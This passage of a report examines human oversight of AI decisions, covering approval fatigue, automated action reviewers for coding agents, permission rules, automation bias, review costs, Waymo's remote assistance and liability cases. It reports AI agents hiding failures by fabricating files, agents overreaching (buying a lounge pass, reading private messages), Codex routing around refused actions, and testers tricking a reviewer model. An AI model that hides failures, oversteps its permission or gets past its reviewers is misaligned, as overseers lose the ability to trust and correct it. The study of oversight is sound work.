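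PRAIM's alerts avoided much of this problem on suspicious scans, because the radiologist gave a verdict before seeing the AI's. A lender can do the same by having officers decide before they see the system's recommendation. Suppose the system and the officers each get 10% of 10,000 applications wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 1,800 applications and make the same mistake on 100. If a second officer who is also right 90% of the time settles the disagreements, 180 of those decisions will be wrong. That makes 280 wrong decisions in total, compared with 1,000 if the system or the first officers decided alone.

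Real mistakes are never wholly unrelated, because some files are hard for everyone, so the lender would gain less than this. It would also have to treat a disagreement as a reason for a further look, as screening programmes do. Under ordinary sign-off, the officer's view prevails. If the officer is right in only half of the 1,800 disagreements, as in this example, the lender ends up with 1,000 wrong decisions, the same number as without the officer.

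## Whether people keep checking when there is much to approve

A loan officer who can catch the system's mistakes may still stop looking for them after a few hundred files. Most studies can't detect this. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. Some of the best evidence on approval over long periods now comes from programmers, who approve AI agents' actions all day.

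### How checking fades

Suppose the lender's system is wrong on 2% of applications. An officer who clears 400 files in a morning will meet about eight mistakes. If she skips a check, there is a 98% chance that there was nothing to find. The lender seldom learns about wrongful refusals, so she rarely hears about the ones she missed. She comes to believe from experience that a glance is enough.

Approving then becomes a habit, and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the AI company Anthropic wrote about its coding agent, calls this "approval fatigue". As files pile up, the officer has less time for each one, so she stops opening the bank statements and reads the system's summary instead. Relying on the summary is probably the most dangerous step, because it can contain the same mistake as the recommendation. If the system has misread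 the applicant's income, the summary will show the wrong income and the refusal will look sensible.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which AI agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files or using a different source when they couldn't reach the right one. A supervisor who reads only an agent's report will approve that work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the decline in checking "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails, so nobody may notice it.

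The officer can reasonably check somewhat less when the system improves, but she can't easily tell whether she is checking less because it has improved or because she is bored.

The two are hard to separate in data on code reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, using 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

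Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The agents' developers updated them during the year, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so better code could also explain their figures.

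### What the developers of coding agents see

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default setting required users to approve each command or file change. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work.

Experienced users give AI agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which amounts to replacing sign-off with a veto. This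 is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the figures don't show how often users stop a dangerous action.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI has seen users of Codex, its coding agent, look for ways around approval requests. Some turn the restrictions off, some write rules that approve far too much in advance, and some approve commands they don't understand. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user. A second AI model reviewed those 720 instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three cases reached the user.

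The reviewing model checked every request and still approved 99% of them. So a 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't show that they are careless, because a careful person would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless.

To find out whether people were reading approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to screen each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

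The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. If Anthropic had required both the check and a person's approval, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and people with something to lose may read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get through more. But 17% is a poor result for an obviously dangerous command, and fatigue is unlikely to explain it because those testers had only just started.

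Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

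A user who is tired of approval requests could set rules once and let the agent follow them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

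One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the ten doubtful ones to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group set their own standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

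| | Person approves every action | Model passes on doubtful actions | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules blocked less because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later. Across the group there were 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and participants were asked to decide the other 199. They approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 cases that the assistant carried out.

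It is unclear why people in this group approved so readily. The strictest participants had already blocked some actions with "never" rules, so the remaining requests went to more permissive people. That can't explain the whole gap, because the group as a whole let through 60% of overreach, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

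Firmer rules would have helped with private data. Every attempt to read it was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking anything the tasks required. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages. For other kinds of action, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

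Overreach in this experiment meant going beyond the task, which can be welcome. The rules of 31 people produced a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight, and all 31 approved it. The session took about 11 minutes and nobody's own money was at risk, so the results are better evidence of how freely people grant permission than of fatigue. The rules group's disadvantage was statistically reliable against the group that approved everything, but not against the group with the model once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

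A lender should check whether each standing rule depends on an officer's review. "Never pay out more than €5,000" works even if no officer is paying attention. "Refer payments above €5,000 to an officer" is an "ask" rule, and it protects the lender only if the officer reads the request.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first file of the day, before fatigue builds up. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When they received recommendations from a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, cites such evidence as a reason to examine how people and software work together, not just the algorithm. A reviewer whom an employer adds to remove a tool's bias may instead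 approve its biased recommendations.

Similar effects appear in medical studies, including the experiment in which wrong suggestions sharply lowered radiologists' accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

Some experts are better at resisting wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 correct answers. Those 38 are only 7% of all assessments, but this probably understates how often wrong advice changed a correct answer, because the AI may have been right in many of the 560.

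*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging trial. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. These errors were usually caught when a cardiologist was in charge, and the cardiologist and AMIE together made fewer errors overall.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The difference may depend on who is checking and why. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their normal work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

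Military training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public changed an initial answer after receiving advice. The cadets did so much less often, and the confidence expressed in the advice influenced them more than whether it came from a person or an AI. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so a lender can't assume that its officers will avoid the same problem because they know their job.

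### Remedies with and without evidence

Automated screening has the largest measured effect. It caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. OpenAI's reviewing model also refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. These figures concern software commands, whose danger a model can often recognise from the text. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers tricked their reviewer into approving commands, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

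Of the remedies that leave the decision to a person, those that make people check independently have the best support. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research that found these the most effective against automation bias. One way is to have officers record a decision before they see the system's answer. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since the experts in the tumour study judged first and still gave up 38 correct answers. It also takes time, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

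Cutting an officer's queue from 400 files to 40 gives her more time to read each one, but doesn't ensure that she will. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a person who gets five requests a day will read each one, while a person who gets 500 will approve a dangerous action around the 300th. Its results come from modelling, not from a test on people. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, which supports the idea, but most of them missed the dangerous command even near the start. In Yan's experiment, overreach made up seven of the model's ten requests, compared with seven of 18 when people approved everything, yet people did not block more of it.

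Choosing approval requests better also requires someone to decide what is risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately. One option is to ask people to approve larger units of work, such as plans. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans, although many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger.

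A strict time limit per file is a bad idea, because time pressure in the tumour study made the errors from automation bias larger, though it left their frequency at about 7%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends limiting how long an officer reviews without a break, which is more promising. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at long runs of approvals. Neither paper tested whether its remedy catches more errors.

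Planted errors clearly work as a measurement, as Anthropic's study showed, but it is less certain that they also keep people alert. In theory they should, because people who check will find mistakes more often. If the lender adds eight planted errors to the officer's eight real ones, she will meet a mistake about every 25 files instead of every 50. The lender must make sure that a planted decision can never reach a customer.

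### Giving reviewers a reason to look

People are more likely to keep checking if their work seems to matter. The eight tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, published in October 2026, each had to review at least five conversations a week between an AI assistant and statistics students. They found the task manageable but repetitive, and one called it "like a chore". They also couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and the course used it to adjust the assistant only once in three months.

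In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now:

- filter conversations and choose which to review
- save a conversation for later
- receive comments on their feedback
- discuss conversations with other tutors
- send messages to students
- see the assistant behave differently because of their earlier feedback

The filter made the work less monotonous, and the tutors valued the discussions. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and for all but one, the sense of connection to other people stayed the same or fell. With eight tutors and no comparison group, the study can't show that the changes caused any of this, and it didn't measure whether the tutors caught more errors.

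Some of the same researchers had earlier asked small groups to check an AI system's grading (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. A lender could similarly tell officers which kinds of file the system gets wrong and show them what happened after their overrides.

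### Telling real review from token review

Managers often look first at the override rate, the share of the system's decisions that reviewers change. With *e* again as the system's error rate, *f* as the share of errors fixed and *s* as the share of correct decisions spoiled, the override rate is

*e* × *f* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Very different reviewers can produce the same figure. Each of these officers overrides 100 decisions out of 10,000, or 1%:

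| | System's errors | Errors fixed | Errors missed | Correct decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer, good system | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer who rarely looks, poor system | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Officer who overrides at random, poor system | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 90 |

A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officers are checking the system's output. A falling rate is equally ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking.

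The share of overrides that are correct identifies the third officer, whose overrides are right only 10% of the time. The lender can measure this share by having another officer decide a sample of the overridden files without seeing either earlier answer. It doesn't distinguish the first two officers, whose overrides are all correct, so the lender needs to plant errors to tell them apart. The first officer would catch all of the planted errors and the second about one in ten, if they are as hard to spot as real ones. Anthropic's command was clearly dangerous, so its testers would probably have caught even fewer subtly dangerous ones.

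A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If an officer catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could be between about 36% and 81%. If the whole team catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The lender should therefore use planted errors mainly to judge the arrangement, and be cautious about using them to judge individual officers.

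Time per case is a useful warning sign. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, reviews that take no longer for more complex cases, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The lender should count only the time an officer spends working on a file, because the total time can include waiting. In the study of code reviewers, the typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code was waiting in a queue, while comments became fewer.

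Officers can game most of these figures once their pay depends on them. They can leave a file open without reading it, or override a few harmless cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers may reuse to assess performance. Planted errors are harder to game as long as officers can't tell them from real ones. If the team catches only five in 100 planted errors and spends ten seconds on each file, sign-off is a token review, and the lender should redesign it or stop relying on it.

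## What review costs and who pays for wrong decisions

A lender pays the loan officers who review its decisions whether or not they catch mistakes. It also pays to train them and to keep spare staff for busy days, and it loses business when applicants tire of waiting. Mistakes lead to refunds, claims, fines and lost customers. But part of the loss from a mistake usually falls on the applicant, and the lender has little financial reason to count that part unless somebody makes it pay for it.

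### The price of a reviewer

Review is especially expensive where few people can do it. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which charges about $318 for each hour its professional staff work. The commission took an average of 148 days to hire someone in 2023, so it can't quickly add reviewers when applications pile up. NuScale Power, a reactor company, spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on one application to certify a design. It changed the design during the review, so the reviewers had to repeat some of their work.

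Dave and colleagues want the company's and the regulator's AI agents to exchange questions and answers directly through a shared standard, while people keep the decisions that matter most for safety. They estimate that this would cut the cost of a typical review from $89 million to $21–44 million, and its length from 42 months to 15. If both sides used AI agents without the standard, they estimate the cost would fall only to $54–74 million. These projections come from the standard's own designers, but they suggest that much of the expense comes from passing documents back and forth, which faster reading doesn't fix. The same may be true of a lender whose officers spend more time waiting for missing payslips than reading files.

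Spare capacity is easy to leave out of the budget. Suppose a lender receives 480 applications on a normal working day and its officers can review 500. If 700 arrive one Monday, 200 are left over, and with only 20 spare reviews a day the backlog lasts another ten working days. With enough officers for 600 reviews a day, the lender would clear it by Tuesday evening, but on most days a fifth of the officers' time would go unused. If the lender won't pay for that time, its officers will probably clear the backlog anyway by reading faster.

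### Companies that cut staff and changed their minds

In February 2024 Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, reported that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting freelance customer service agents.

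Klarna's chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries after the change, according to Customer Experience Dive, although news stories often present the change as a failed replacement. Response times had improved by 82% since the chatbot's launch, and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Klarna had mainly changed its mind about who should answer the remaining third, and one aim of the new hiring was to replace workers at its outside contractors.

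In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs, Information Age reports. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. Calls rose instead, and managers had to arrange overtime, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told the Cootamundra Herald that it "should have been more thorough" in assessing the roles it needed. Running the bot for a few months before announcing any cuts would have cost the bank some wages but shown whether calls fell.

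*What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports a newer case, in which Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Ford vice president who said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and its design requirements would be enough to produce a good product. Ford still uses the tools and credits both them and the engineers for its better quality. Experienced engineers may know about faults that the requirements don't cover, which would make them useful reviewers for the same reason as a loan officer who phones the employer.

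Nobody knows how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. McClune cites a forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that employers will rehire 30% of the people they replaced by 2029. She adds that some senior staff return as higher-paid contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. Published cases are a poor guide because companies prefer not to publicize reversals and successful replacements get little news coverage.

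Some replacements of people by AI have lasted. Waymo, the American driverless-car company, gives over 400,000 rides a week. Its fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo has replaced the driver, but it still employs people to help when a car's software cannot determine what to do.

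### One person for forty-three cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. At that ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents.

Waymo's agents answer requests from cars instead of trying to watch them continuously, which no one could do for 43 cars at once. The driving system can accept or reject the agents' advice. This is a form of selective automation, so its safety depends on the car detecting when it needs help.

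The number of agents who are busy at any moment is, on average,

*N* × *r* × *t*

where *N* is the number of cars on the road, *r* is how many requests each car sends per hour, and *t* is how long a request takes, in hours. Suppose each of an agent's 43 cars sends one request an hour and each takes 30 seconds. The agent is then busy about 36% of the time. If something makes every car send four requests an hour, 172 arrive and the agent can answer only 120, so 52 are still waiting at the end of the hour.

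Outsiders don't know the real value of *r* in this formula. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies the senator asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Human Progress argues that Waymo's ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably right, but the ratio would be the same whether each car needed help once an hour or once a day.

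The main limit on the ratio is that cars may need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an agent and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. It suspended the service 55 minutes later.

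Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these had ordinary causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Agents may have to free these cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

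According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule during early deployment. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and it now tells the cars when an area has lost power so that they ask for confirmation less often. It therefore responded to a shortage of reviewers partly by requiring less review. This is sensible if the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo believes, but a company under pressure could make the same change without good evidence.

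A lender's difficult cases can also arrive together. If a large local employer closes, hundreds of applicants may have unusual income in the same week, and the system will refer them all to officers.

Regulators can also set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles, though they have since loosened the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed about 1,000 operators on duty. The Chinese and Waymo operators may not do the same job, since someone who must monitor cars continuously can cover far fewer than someone who only answers requests.

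US crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, a failure that more agents would not have prevented. The companies had all assured Senator Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. In March 2026 Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the industry's remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

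### When the company doesn't bear the whole loss

In the earlier lending example, a mistake cost €200, a review cost €8 and officers were right 92% of the time, so an officer should review any application on which the system was less than 88% confident. Suppose now that only €50 of the €200 falls on the lender and the applicant bears the rest. The lender and the applicant will want different thresholds:

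| Whose costs count | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a review | Send to an officer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | €50 | €8 | 76% |
| Everyone's | €200 | €8 | 88% |
| The applicant's | €150 | nothing | 92% |

If the system is 80% confident, a review reduces the expected loss by €24, saving the lender €6 and the applicant €18. The review would cost the lender €8, so it leaves the decision to the system. This is rational for the lender, which would make the same choice even if it knew exactly how often its officers and its system are right.

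Sometimes the applicant wants less review than the lender does. Someone whom the system would correctly approve in seconds gains nothing by waiting three days for a loan officer, but the lender may want the check because it bears most of the loss from a default.

Refunds and damages are supposed to move the applicant's loss back to the company. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how much effort that can take. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reductions after travel.

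Moffatt applied within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

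In February 2024, 15 months after the flights, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which covered the C$650.88 he had overpaid plus interest and fees. If ten customers, including Moffatt, had each overpaid that amount because of the same answer, and only he had pursued a claim, the airline would have come out about C$5,700 ahead, before its own costs in the case and any lost business. The publicity may well have cost it more, but most small errors never reach the news.

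Rulings from this kind of tribunal do not bind the courts. The airline's contractual defence failed because the airline never produced the contract terms it relied on, so another company might do better with a clear disclaimer.

### Who is liable under each arrangement

A person harmed by a lender's decision will usually claim against the lender, whichever arrangement it uses. In most legal systems an employer answers for mistakes its employees make at work, and Moffatt's case suggests that a company can't treat its software as a separate party. The arrangement mostly changes what the two sides will argue about:

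| Arrangement | Likely argument about the lender's fault |
|---|---|
| Sign-off | whether the officer could have caught the error |
| Veto | whether anyone was watching and had time to act |
| Selective automation | whether the lender had tested the scores and set a reasonable threshold |
| Standing rules | whether the limits were sensible and actually worked |
| After-the-fact review | whether the lender knew of the fault and carried on |
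| Review only on appeal | whether the reviewer considered the complaint properly |
| Replacement | whether the lender should have used the system for this task at all |

The lender may then try to recover its loss from the provider under their contract. In the EU, people can sometimes claim against the provider directly. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers defective software and does not require proof of fault. But it compensates for harms such as injury and damaged property, so it won't help someone whose only loss is a loan.

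Sign-off raises the hardest problem, because an officer's name is on a decision that the officer may not really have controlled. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta addresses this in a 2026 paper on Spanish and French law, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She argues that fault should depend on whether the reviewer had a real capacity to control the process and used it. She sets four conditions:

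- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of disagreeing with it
- effective power to intervene

These resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but here they help decide who pays. An officer with 36 seconds and only a score would fail at least the first condition. Before holding the lender or the provider liable, a court would still have to ask who controlled the relevant conditions, such as the officer's workload, the design of the screen or the quality of the scores.

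The claimant must also show that the poor oversight caused the loss. Silva Urdaneta would sometimes allow a claim for the loss of a chance, which lets the claimant recover a share of the loss equal to the chance that proper oversight would have prevented it. If a proper review would have caught 30% of such errors, an applicant who lost €2,000 could recover €600. If even a careful officer would have caught only 5%, the applicant could recover €100. The lender would then pay least where human review was least able to help, unless the court also faulted it for relying on review at all.

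### Blame for the person nearest the failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the problem with such signatures in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

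One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the control room's designers had given them a misleading display.

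Operators are sometimes at fault, however. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have braked, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a person watches a car drive itself. One can hold the driver responsible and still think that Uber escaped too lightly, since it designed a job so likely to produce inattention.

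### Paying for a signature

An organisation has a reason to want human sign-off if it expects the person who signs to take the blame for wrong decisions. Suppose a loan officer costs €30 an hour and spends 36 seconds on each file. Signing off 10,000 files a month then costs €3,000. If an insurer cuts a lender's premium by €5,000 a month for having officers sign off every decision, the lender gains €2,000 a month even if the officers never catch a mistake.

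Contracts can also encourage token review. A software supplier may require its customers to have a person check every output. If a lender skips the check and an applicant sues, the supplier can say that the lender broke the terms. The lender can avoid that complaint with little effort by having an officer click "approve". This also benefits the supplier, because someone at the lender has accepted the output. Some laws add to the incentive. California's consumer rules, for example, exempt systems whose output a person properly reviews.

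Defenders of liability can reasonably reply that people check more carefully when they have to pay for mistakes. In the lending example, making the lender bear the whole €200 would raise its threshold from 76% to 88%, so officers would review more of the doubtful cases. It would also give the lender a reason to find out whether those reviews work. The risk of costly breaches was one of Suade Labs' reasons for choosing sign-off.

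Whether liability leads to real checking or only signatures depends on what courts accept as a defence. If a signature is enough, the lender will spend as little as possible to get one. The 36-second approval becomes evidence against the lender if courts ask, as Silva Urdaneta proposes, whether the officer had the documents, the time and the power to refuse. Insurers could apply a similar test by basing the discount on how many planted errors the officers catch.

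It also matters who pays for a wrong decision. An officer who is personally at risk may decide that agreeing with the system is safer, because she is likely to be blamed alone for a bad loan made against its advice but to share the blame for a wrongful refusal that followed it. The threat of a claim is more likely to improve the checking if it falls on the lender, because the lender can hire more staff and change the screen, and the officer can't.

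## How practitioners choose in practice

A loan officer's employer usually decides how she works with AI, while programmers who use AI agents often decide for themselves how closely to supervise them. Much of the recent research on how people make this choice is about programmers.

### Where developers draw the line

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers placed each answer on a five-level scale adapted from Endsley and Kiris (1995).

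| Level | What the AI does | What the developer does | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | everything | no AI |
| 2 | suggests | decides and produces the work | advice only |
| 3 | produces the work | approves it before it takes effect | sign-off |
| 4 | decides and acts | can veto | veto |
| 5 | decides and acts | little or nothing | replacement |

The median answer was level 3, and 74% of the 1,535 answers were at that level or below. In the rest, developers gave up sign-off, and they accepted full automation (16%) more often than they kept a veto (10%).

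The median was also level 3 for writing code, for testing and security, and for running systems. It was level 2 for design and planning, and for a mixed group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. The limits also varied within these groups. Many developers would let AI write tests and scan for security flaws, but wanted to approve the results of code review themselves.

Their reasons differed by task. One developer wanted AI to support design but not lead it, because a mistake there "can derail entire projects". Another said that relationships are important in mentoring. A third said that approving code "puts my name on it", and a fourth enjoyed programming and did not want to hand it over.

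The developers also rated their tasks, which let the researchers test some of these reasons. When developers felt one standard deviation more accountable for a task, the odds that they would let AI produce the work were 18% lower. The odds that they would give up sign-off were 22% lower for tasks they identified with more strongly and 20% higher for more demanding tasks. For a developer with a 26% chance of giving up sign-off, these differences would change that chance to about 22% and 30%, respectively. The task's importance made no measurable difference.

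Together, the measured factors explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%. Two developers with similar jobs may therefore choose very different levels of oversight, and a lender that lets each officer choose could end up with several arrangements for the same type of loan.

The survey has some weaknesses. The researchers invited 8,000 developers and used answers from 448, partly because they excluded people who wrote too little to classify. Those who remained may have had stronger views than their colleagues. Three language models inferred the levels from short written answers. Two researchers rechecked a sample and largely agreed with the classifications, but some answers are ambiguous. One developer wrote that a manager could specify the tests "and AI handles it", which was counted as full automation, but the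 developer might still have wanted a veto. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools and employs two of the researchers. The researchers reasonably argue that the company's enthusiasm for AI makes its developers' remaining objections more convincing.

### Permission for single actions

Developers also make smaller choices while an agent works, such as whether it may delete a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about these choices. They then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether the interviewees' habits were common, and 107 of them answered the questions about permission.

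| Response to a request | Circumstance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | the agent will only read | 98.1% |
| | the agent runs in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | the access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| | they trust the tool or its supplier | 57.0% |
| Less likely to grant | the agent wants to delete files | 69.2% |
| | the request does not fit the task | 67.3% |
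| Would never grant | access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | full administrator rights | 56.1% |

People rely on these rules of thumb partly because they can't see everything an agent does. They ask how far the agent can reach, what could go wrong, whether they have seen a similar request before and whether the request makes sense for the job. These questions are sensible, but familiarity can mislead. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked similar.

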